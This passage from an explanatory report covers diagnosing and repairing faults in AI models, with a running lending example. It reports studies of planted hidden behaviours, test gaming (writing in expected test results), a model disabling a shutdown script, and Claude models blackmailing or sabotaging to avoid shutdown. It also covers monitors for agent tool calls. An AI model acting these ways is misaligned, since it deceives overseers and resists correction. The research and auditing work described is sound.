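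Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with OpenAI's earlier approach, which selects the features whose activity differs most between a faulty model and a good one. Such a difference may be a training side effect unrelated to the fault. Among the top 100 features from each method, more of those chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Attribution can also produce its list from the faulty model alone, which helps when no good earlier version exists.

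This helps shorten a list of possible causes, but the engineer has to reproduce the fault first to obtain the pairs of answers. It also doesn't identify which training data or reward strengthened the feature. In the health example, the researchers already knew the cause because they had chosen a model with bad training. They compared two methods that both look inside the model, so the study doesn't establish that either would work better than searching the training data or repeatedly editing the prompt.

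### Do internal tools help investigators find faults?

To test tools for finding the cause of a failure, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to look for it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't be retested on a fault it already knows, so later studies mostly use AI investigators.

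*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could write 25,000 tokens, then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

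| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

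The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They did better than ordinary chat only when used with the helper, because it produced many varied prompts at once.

How much tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

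Tools that read a model's internal activity made a large difference in some cases. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest target. That rose to 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about regulation and criticism of government, and to 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But with two of the tools that only sent prompts, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs.

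Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competition problems, so the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In other runs, steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads. A stronger investigator might waste less effort, and these figures come from a small model with a strict budget. The budget makes the study relevant to urgent work, although the study measured success within a limit, not the time saved.

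Other studies with planted faults also give mixed or negative results. *Pando* (2026) tested models that had learned a decision rule over ten named fields, like a simple lending rule, and asked agents to predict further decisions. It reports negative results for current internal tools even in this simplified setting. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an investigator looked for biases in 163 medical models. All three internal methods helped find racial bias, but steering lowered the success rate for age bias by 21 percentage points. Chat alone worked best on models that tended to mention their bias.

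Planted faults may also be easier to detect internally than natural ones, because narrow training leaves a concentrated trace. *Would this change your answer?* therefore studied unexpected behaviour in unaltered models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain code that called a random-number function with the values 10 and 2. The model said the results ranged from 2 to 9, but they ranged from 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the function's input names, "max" and "min", caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

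An investigation of this kind involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. The researchers then gave another AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. They usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The ordinary-language descriptions included such a link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit did change the behaviour.

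The result is more credible because the lead researcher, Adam Karvonen, had also led the work on activation oracles. An important limit is that the study did not test steering or ablation. The agents could read the model's activity but not change it, since changing it would have come too close to running the experiment itself. Barez and colleagues call adapting internal tools to help investigating agents an open challenge.

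For language models, experiments with the prompt are the better first step because they are quick to run and measure cause and effect directly. Tools that examine the model's internals make more sense when those experiments have failed and the investigator needs new ideas.

### Google DeepMind's case for simple methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position in December 2025, after a year of moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team wrote in its summary that "most existing interpretability techniques struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The full post, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt, and adding complexity only when they fail.

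In the team's main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Applying internal methods to such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

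The experiment shows that the conflict between the instructions mattered. It is weaker evidence that the model was merely confused, because a model that gave little weight to being shut down might also comply once the instruction was explicit. The approach also depends on readable reasoning, which has become less reliable in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

DeepMind's advice is about where to start, and the post includes a case in which the simple method used the model's internal activity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity as it ran, the measured rate rose to about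 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

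## Correcting the model once the cause is known

Engineers can repair a model by changing its prompt, weights or training, or by subtracting a direction from its activity, the method Anthropic used to expose misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readable models allow more precise repairs. An engineer can redraw one curve of an additive model, and a loan officer can correct one score in a concept bottleneck model. In an ordinary language model, the fast repairs tend not to remove the cause of the problem.

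Suppose a lender uses a language model to write letters to refused applicants, and the letters have begun to recommend payday loans. An engineer has traced the recommendations to marketing texts that a colleague added to the training data.

| Repair | Typical speed | Reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes | Every request that includes the prompt | The model doesn't always comply, and other answers may get worse |
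| Steer the model | Minutes, once someone has the direction | All text written while steering is on | Clumsy text, or loss of behaviour the lender wants |
| Edit the weights | Minutes to hours | One fact, ideally however users ask about it | Related facts stay out of date, and other abilities suffer |
| Remove the data or reward and retrain | Days to weeks | The whole model | High cost, new faults, or no effect if the diagnosis was wrong |
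| Revert to an earlier version | Minutes, if the lender kept it | Everything that changed since | Old faults return and improvements disappear |

The lender might combine these fixes by reverting today, if the old version was free of the fault, and retraining without the marketing texts over the following weeks. When OpenAI's next model was already in training, the company settled for a prompt instruction against mentioning goblins, which left the habit in the weights.

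### Steering with a concept's own direction

Steering requires a direction that stands for whatever the engineer wants to change. Each named concept in Steerling-8B has its own direction K. Madsen and colleagues scale K to length 1, call the result e, and add it to the model's activity at every masked position:

h ← h + γe

They repeat this in every layer from a chosen one onward, so the effect builds up before it reaches the concept module. A positive γ brings the concept into the text, and a negative γ pushes the text away from it.

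The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others, because their directions differ in how strongly they raise the logits of particular tokens. The team therefore sets the strength for each concept separately:

γ = τ / maxᵧ(e·Wᵧ)

The denominator is the most that one unit of the direction raises any token's logit, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If τ is 6, a concept whose direction raises a logit by at most 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 12, and one whose direction raises a logit by at most 2 per unit gets a strength of 3.

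### Why suppression needs a gate

The engineer could keep payday loans out of the letters by subtracting the concept's contribution from the logits, but this can also promote unrelated words. A concept that raises the logits of some tokens usually lowers those of others, and subtraction reverses both effects. Suppose the concept contributes +1.5 to "payday" and −0.8 to "garden". Subtracting it with a strength of 2 lowers the logit of "payday" by 3.0 but raises that of "garden" by 1.6. "Garden" becomes about five times as likely relative to words the concept doesn't affect, and the letters may start to mention gardens. Madsen and colleagues give a real example in which plain subtraction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints".

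Their solution is to subtract only positive contributions:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a)

Here a is the concept's contribution to the token and s is the strength. The logit for "payday" still drops by 3.0, while the logit for "garden" stays the same. The team combines this gate with a negative γ in the hidden layers. The hidden-layer step is still plain subtraction, so a strongly negative γ could bring back some unrelated words.

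### What steering achieves and what it costs

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the text. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either is low.

| Base model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
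|---|---|---|---|
| After the main training run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the second run, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text so much worse that prompting worked better overall. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The team's explanation is that the model had not learned to respond to an added direction because it had never encountered one in training.

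The second run therefore included four short practice phases. The team added a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept, and trained the model to activate the concept there and to favour words typical of it. In a smaller trial, adding these phases raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 and hardly changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks. After the second run, steering the model still scored no better than prompting it had before the run.

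The test also measured how well steering introduces a concept, but the lender wants to suppress one. An engineer would have to test suppression separately, and should check whether the letters recommend "cash advances" instead.

### Directions estimated after training

For most models, someone has to estimate a direction from the finished model's activity. Madsen and colleagues object that such estimates depend on the method used. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, nevertheless found estimated directions that worked well. They caused emergent misalignment in copies of GPT-4o by training them on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which had become more active. They steered with the top 1,000, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers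 became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the faulty models reduced their misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the feature worked almost completely on a model trained to write insecure code but not on one trained to give bad legal information. OpenAI adds that steering with a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument".

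Restoring a feature that the bad training had weakened had fewer side effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is most active at the marker where an assistant's answer begins, and whose activity had fallen the most. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the faulty models, while every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

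These results weaken the case for built-in directions. The direction for OpenAI's assistant feature was an estimate, yet steering with it did little harm to the text, whereas many of Steerling-8B's exact directions had no effect until the model was trained to respond to them. The scores are not comparable because the tests were different, but an exact direction is clearly not enough for good steering. The practical advantage of Steerling-8B is that an engineer can look up a concept instead of searching through millions of features. This helps with a listed concept such as payday loans, but it would not have helped with the toxic persona unless someone had put it on the list.

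Suppressing a feature can also remove a safeguard. In a preliminary experiment by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions, but only 48.1% of them when the user announced a harmful purpose. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. That is good evidence for the cause of the wrong answers, but suppressing the feature as a repair would make the model more useful to people who have said they mean harm.

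### Editing a single fact

Suppose the letters also give an old address for the financial ombudsman. Weight editing tries to replace this one fact without retraining the model. Methods such as MEMIT treat part of a layer as a lookup table. When the text mentions the ombudsman, the activity k acts as a key, and the weights W turn it into a value Wk that carries what the model has learned about the ombudsman. The engineer first computes a value v that would lead the model to write the new address. In its simplest form, the edit is then

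W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Here (v − Wk)kᵀ is a table the same size as W, made by multiplying every number in v − Wk by every number in k. Applying the new weights to k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v.

The edit also changes the result for any other key k′ that overlaps with k. The shift is (k·k′)/(k·k) times the full change. An overlap of 1% hardly matters for one edit, but the shifts from 1,000 such edits, each in a random direction, typically add up to about a third of a full edit (√1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32). MEMIT limits the damage by accounting for the model's usual keys and spreading the change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect existing knowledge.

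*SCAN* (2026) lists the four usual tests of an edit. The model should give the new fact, give it however the question is worded, leave unrelated facts alone and keep its general abilities.

These tests can miss related facts that should also change. If the ombudsman has moved from Vienna to Graz, the postcode and the directions for visitors are different as well. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change weights scored below 50% on such facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, because the model can then work out the consequences from the text.

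Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. In the medical tests of *MedKIT* (2026), MEMIT and AlphaEdit strongly disturbed neighbouring facts and weakened general abilities, while supplying the new knowledge through retrieved documents or the prompt did negligible damage. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) adds that researchers usually check a list of related facts drawn up in advance, so they miss damage to facts they didn't think to connect with the edit.

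### A thousand successful edits and a broken model

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in each of five combinations of model and method, mostly with published settings. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, fell to the level of guessing. Meanwhile, the measured success of the edits stayed at 100% and the check on unrelated facts looked normal, so a developer who ran only those two checks would have missed the damage.

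Another combination, gentle fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. Anand then ran a deliberately harsh test, asking about facts that no edit had touched and supplying a correct document, an outdated one and one meant to mislead with every question. The unedited model answered 59.2% of these questions correctly and the edited model 47.1%. MEMIT reduced the figure to 45.4%, with a small loss on MMLU. Gentle fine-tuning also roughly tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, but general damage does not seem to explain the drop in correct answers. Random changes to the weights that cut the MMLU score to about 37% did less harm to the model's judgement of documents.

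Newer methods may be safer. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that editing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially damaged a model's mathematics, sentiment recognition and simple inference, whereas its own method preserved nearly all of these abilities after 10,000 edits. With the method introduced in *FisherEdit* (2026), the edited model's perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. In both cases the developers tested their own method, and these measures would not detect the loss of judgement that Anand found.

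Most of this evidence concerns hundreds or thousands of edits, so editing in a single new address is much less risky. The lender still has little reason to edit the weights when it can put the address in the prompt or in a retrieved document. It should be especially wary of combining the two approaches, since a heavily edited model may evaluate retrieved documents poorly.

### When the symptom goes and the cause stays

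Retraining has broader effects than an edit, but it can also remove a symptom without correcting its cause. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model, which gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, on 120 examples of good behaviour. Secure code lowered the rate to 0.1%, and correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. After further training, however, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other topics but had not fully corrected the original fault.

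In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

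This success was partly misleading, because training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The company would have lost the ability to detect the problem with these tests, while much of the problem remained. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model misbehaved mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests it acted on its own and used tools.

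Training on data that looked much less like the tests generalized better. In one dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about as far as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the team left out this step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

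Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on older models and showed that the best of them carry over to different situations, but a typical correction may not.

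AI agents have also designed such corrections. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), agents found training methods that improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of failure they worked on, including deception and privacy violations, without making the models less capable. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who plans such training should repeat the tests afterwards.

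In the lender's case, a prompt that forbids payday loans fixes only the symptom. The model may also have learned from the marketing texts to play down the cost of credit or to urge people to act quickly, and the prompt would not change that. Removing the texts and retraining is the better repair, although the engineer should still check the new model for these behaviors.

### Checks after a repair

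The engineer should first retest the original failure with the saved applications and the same settings. A small batch can miss a rare fault. If none of 300 letters has the fault, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

The next tests use close variants, such as applications in other languages, letters to people in urgent need of money, and products that resemble payday loans but have different names. Some tests should check whether the repair went too far. For example, the model should still answer an applicant who asks what a payday loan costs.

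*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful plan for checking a correction's effect on unrelated tasks. It tests whether the model can still produce the edited words in other contexts where they are correct, measures how far the model's predictions shift on random text, and runs standard tests of ability. It also makes 100 edits in three different orders and rechecks earlier ones along the way, since a new repair can undo an old one. Anand's results suggest adding a test with conflicting documents for any product that relies on retrieval.

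The last check needs cases that played no part in designing the repair, chosen by someone other than the engineer before the work starts. If the engineer looks at the failures among them and adjusts the repair, the next check needs new cases. Good results on cases similar to those used in training can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of its blackmail tests, and the model did almost perfectly on those tests but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Nanda notes that it was also good at recognising tests, so real letters from the live system are better test material than obviously artificial ones.

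Internal measurements can reveal a problem that all these tests miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad examples into correct training data, the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. After removing bad data, an engineer can check whether such a feature has returned to its old level. This measurement becomes unreliable if someone uses it as a training target.

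## Weighing the costs of explainability in a product

Checking repairs takes staff time, as does producing the records and readable models that help engineers find faults. A company has to decide how much of this work is worth paying for. Some expenses, such as computing, are easy to measure, but other drawbacks appear only once people read the explanations and act on them.

### Where the costs arise

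An additive model's explanation takes almost no extra computation, because it displays terms the model has already added up. Explaining a black box can take far more computation than the prediction itself. An exact SHAP calculation for 20 input variables needs the model's average output for each of their 2²⁰ (about a million) possible subsets. Practical versions sample the subsets or, for models made of decision trees, use a faster method called TreeSHAP. The overhead of making language models readable varies just as widely. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B, while OpenAI's sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones.

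Explanations can also slow a product down. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, one developer reported that responses took one to two seconds longer after a switch from concise to detailed summaries of an OpenAI model's reasoning. A delay of that size matters in a live conversation but hardly at all in a loan decision.

Labelling is expensive when a model has to learn named concepts. Suppose a lender wants 50,000 letters labelled for 10 concepts each, and each label takes a person six seconds. The labelling would take about 830 hours, and the lender would have to go through the letters again whenever it added a concept. Guide Labs avoided this by having a language model write the labels, which made them cheaper but rougher.

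Explanations also take time to read. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that helps a financial institution find money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. SHAP had become the standard way to explain such alerts, but its charts take statistical training to read and slow down analysts who handle hundreds of alerts a day. An extra 30 seconds on each of 300 alerts adds up to two and a half hours. The developers had a language model turn the SHAP values into a short written account, which is faster to read. But the account may misstate the values, which may themselves misrepresent what the model did, so analysts should be able to open the original numbers with one click.

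Detailed explanations can let a competitor copy the model. In a linear model, each input variable contributes its weight times its value. If an applicant's debts are 0.6 of annual income and their listed contribution to the score is −1.2, the weight must be −2.0. One complete explanation can reveal all 20 weights of a 20-variable model, while a competitor who sees only scores would need at least 21 applications. Giving the main reasons in words reveals much less. Explanations can also expose personal data, for instance when a lender justifies a refusal by describing similar customers who defaulted.

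Explanations may also help people game the system. An applicant who learns that debts count against the loan may pay some off, which is good for both sides, or may move them into a relative's name for a week. In 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied this problem in a field experiment in Kenya, where an app paid people according to how they used their phones. Decision rules that accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour worked better than rules from ordinary machine learning. This suggests that a lender should worry less about disclosure and more about relying on facts that applicants can easily manipulate. Fraud detection is harder because suspects are trying to avoid being caught, but a bank can explain an alert fully to its analysts without telling the suspect anything.

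### Who gets the explanations

Faced with these costs, companies have mostly built explanations for their own staff. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that most of the explanation tools in use helped engineers debug models, while few served the people affected by the models' decisions. The same year, Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The designers described a gap between what explanation algorithms produce and what users ask. They said users ask why the system gave a particular answer, but also how reliable it is and what data it learned from.

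Both studies predate today's language model products, and neither shows what proportion of companies work this way. But the pattern makes economic sense. An engineer who finds a fault saves the company money within days, and can use a rough explanation because the next step is to test it. An explanation for customers has to be short, correct and safe to publish, and it mostly benefits the customer. Companies are therefore likely to build fewer of these explanations than would be good for the public, which is the best argument for requiring some of them by law.

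### Why AI companies show summaries of reasoning

The makers of the leading language models already have an explanation that takes no extra work to produce, the model's chain of thought, but they withhold most of it. OpenAI says in *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written for GPT-5.5, that it does not expose the raw reasoning but offers a summary to developers who ask for one. Some have to verify their organisation first. Vercel, which resells access to many models, still lists the summary option in its instructions for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic never shows the raw text either. Google offers "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts" and says in *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean page of its documentation, that it returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form.

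| Company | Raw reasoning of hosted models | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden | Only on request |
| Anthropic | Hidden | On or off, and off by default on many models |
| Google | Encrypted | Optional, and sometimes empty |

The companies' main stated reason for withholding full reasoning is to protect their models from competitors. Someone who collects enough of a model's reasoning can use it to train another model, which is known as distillation. Anthropic says people do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that it encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop them. An earlier version of its documentation, *Extended thinking*, said only that summaries prevented "misuse".

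OpenAI gave more reasons for hiding a model's chain of thought when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and monitoring. The company wanted to check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it did not want to train the model to keep that text polite or compliant with its policies. It also did not want to show users text that had no such training. The monitoring argument is serious, because customers who could read every chain of thought would constantly press the company to make it presentable. But it only justifies hiding the text from the general public, not from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

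When a model's reasoning is hidden, developers pay for text they cannot read, because OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for the full reasoning. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning, so a customer could not check 86% of the billed output. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's rules on this in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* and called them frustrating. Under the same rules, a different model writes the summaries of the reasoning, so a summary can misrepresent even faithful reasoning. Developers also cannot edit hidden reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it.

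Summaries can also change or disappear without warning. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex found empty placeholders where its summaries had been. OpenAI fixed the placeholders, but one user in the thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* gave the same puzzle to the same model through Codex and through the paid developer interface. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the developer interface returned whole paragraphs. A Google customer reported a similar loss in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*. These are individual complaints, but they show why a company should not build an audit process on a feature its supplier can withdraw.

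A lender that needs the full text of a model's reasoning can use a model with public weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open models. The lender gives up some capability and has to run the model itself, but it also gains access to the model's internal activity.

### Monitoring through internals at Barclays

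In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at the bank Barclays, studied what a financial company could do with that access. They tried several methods for examining a model's internals on small public models. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 a sentence about a company with good earnings and decoded the model's prediction for the share price at each layer. The early layers favoured "fall", and the later ones favoured "rise". The paper presented such uses as possibilities, since the methods were "not yet widely known or implemented in real-world financial systems", and its views are the analysts' own.

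Their second paper deals with a more practical problem. An AI agent that answers a client's question may need a tool, for example to look up a balance sheet. If it skips the lookup and answers from memory, every later step may build on a wrong figure. Logs reveal this only afterwards. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, therefore built a monitor that reads the model's internal activity before each action. It works in three steps:

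1. It averages the model's activity over the last 32 tokens, at six layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B or four layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B.
2. Sparse autoencoders turn these averages into a list of feature strengths, z.
3. A probe computes the probability that the step requires a tool, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where w holds a learned weight for each feature and b is a constant. A second probe rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.

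A bank could then allow the action, send it to a person or block it. Low-risk calls mostly retrieve information, while high-risk ones include logging in to accounts and sending messages outside the company.

The first probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma on steps from a public Nvidia dataset that the probes had not been trained on. For GPT-OSS, it missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised false alarms on 225 of the 966 that didn't. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day that don't need a tool would trigger about 2,300 false alarms, too many for people to review. The probe was more useful for catching omissions. When the researchers replayed the tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures.

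The second probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but rating every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low-risk. The probe's results on high-risk calls matter more to a bank. It recognised 49 of the 69 and rated 17 of the others as low-risk.

Here too, the probe that used readable features predicted less accurately on this dataset than one that used the model's raw activity. Tatsat and Shater kept the features because they let an auditor see what contributed to a warning. Some of the labels are useful. Gemma's strongest features for risk concern passwords and logins, as one would hope, but its top feature for needing a tool is labelled "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which would help an auditor very little. Removing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. This shows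 which features the monitor depends on, but the researchers did not test whether the same features cause the agent to call a tool.

These experiments used public models and data, so they do not show how the monitor would perform on a bank's own tasks. On a second public benchmark, the first probe still matched the right answer 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS, but Tatsat and Shater advise recalibrating the alarm threshold for each new set of tools. A bank could use the more accurate probe to raise alarms and the readable features to investigate them.

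### The legal minimum in December 2026

For lenders, some explanations are compulsory.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, for the person concerned | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system clear enough for the company using it to interpret its output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
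| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for the person affected | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| US Regulation B | Specific main reasons for refusing credit | In force |

In its 2025 ruling on the Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't let a company refuse an explanation just by declaring the information a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. A separate draft regulation would amend the GDPR, but the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026, according to the lawyer Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*.

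In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system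 as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this would let a lender avoid both articles by keeping an old credit model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

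The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its circular on complex algorithms, but this did not change Regulation B. Colorado's additional duties for banks start on 1 January 2027.

None of these rules requires an inherently interpretable model, so a lender can use a black box and explain its decisions afterwards. But if an explanation is unfaithful, the refusal letter may give the wrong reasons, and the lender may be breaking the law without knowing it. With an additive model, the lender can take the reasons directly from the model's terms.

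### A lender's choice, worked through

Suppose a lender has built two models that satisfy the lender's legal obligations and cost the same to run. One is a readable additive model, and the other is a slightly more accurate black box. The figures below are invented.

| Difference between the models | Assumptions | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| The readable model lets through more defaults | 40,000 loans, a default rate of 4.0% instead of 3.9%, €3,000 lost per default | €120,000 in favour of the black box |
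| Loan officers review its decisions faster | 10,000 reviews, 3 minutes saved on each, €40 an hour | €20,000 in favour of the readable model |
| Engineers find its faults sooner | One serious fault every two years, found 6 weeks sooner, €20,000 lost per week | €60,000 in favour of the readable model |

The weekly loss is based on the assumption that a fault makes the lender refuse 200 good applicants a week, each worth €100 in profit. On these figures, the black box is better by €40,000 a year.

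To see how firm that result is, the lender can vary one assumption at a time over a plausible range.

| Assumption | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in default rate | 0.08 to 0.12 percentage points | Black box ahead by €16,000 to €64,000 |
| Review time saved | 1 to 5 minutes | Black box ahead by €53,000 to €27,000 |
| How much sooner engineers find a fault | 1 to 20 weeks | Black box ahead by €90,000, or readable model ahead by €100,000 |

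Only the last assumption changes which model comes out ahead. The readable model wins if it reveals faults more than 10 weeks sooner. The range for this assumption is wide because some faults stay hidden for years. In the pneumonia data, the misleading effects of chronic lung disease and chest pain went unnoticed for about twenty years. The range for default rates is narrow because the lender can compare both models on several years of past loans. With only one year of data, the lender would be much less certain of the difference.

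Companies usually measure the accuracy gap carefully but guess at the cost of finding faults late, or leave it out. The lender could estimate that cost by planting a few realistic faults in copies of both models and timing how long engineers who don't know about the faults take to notice a problem and locate its source.

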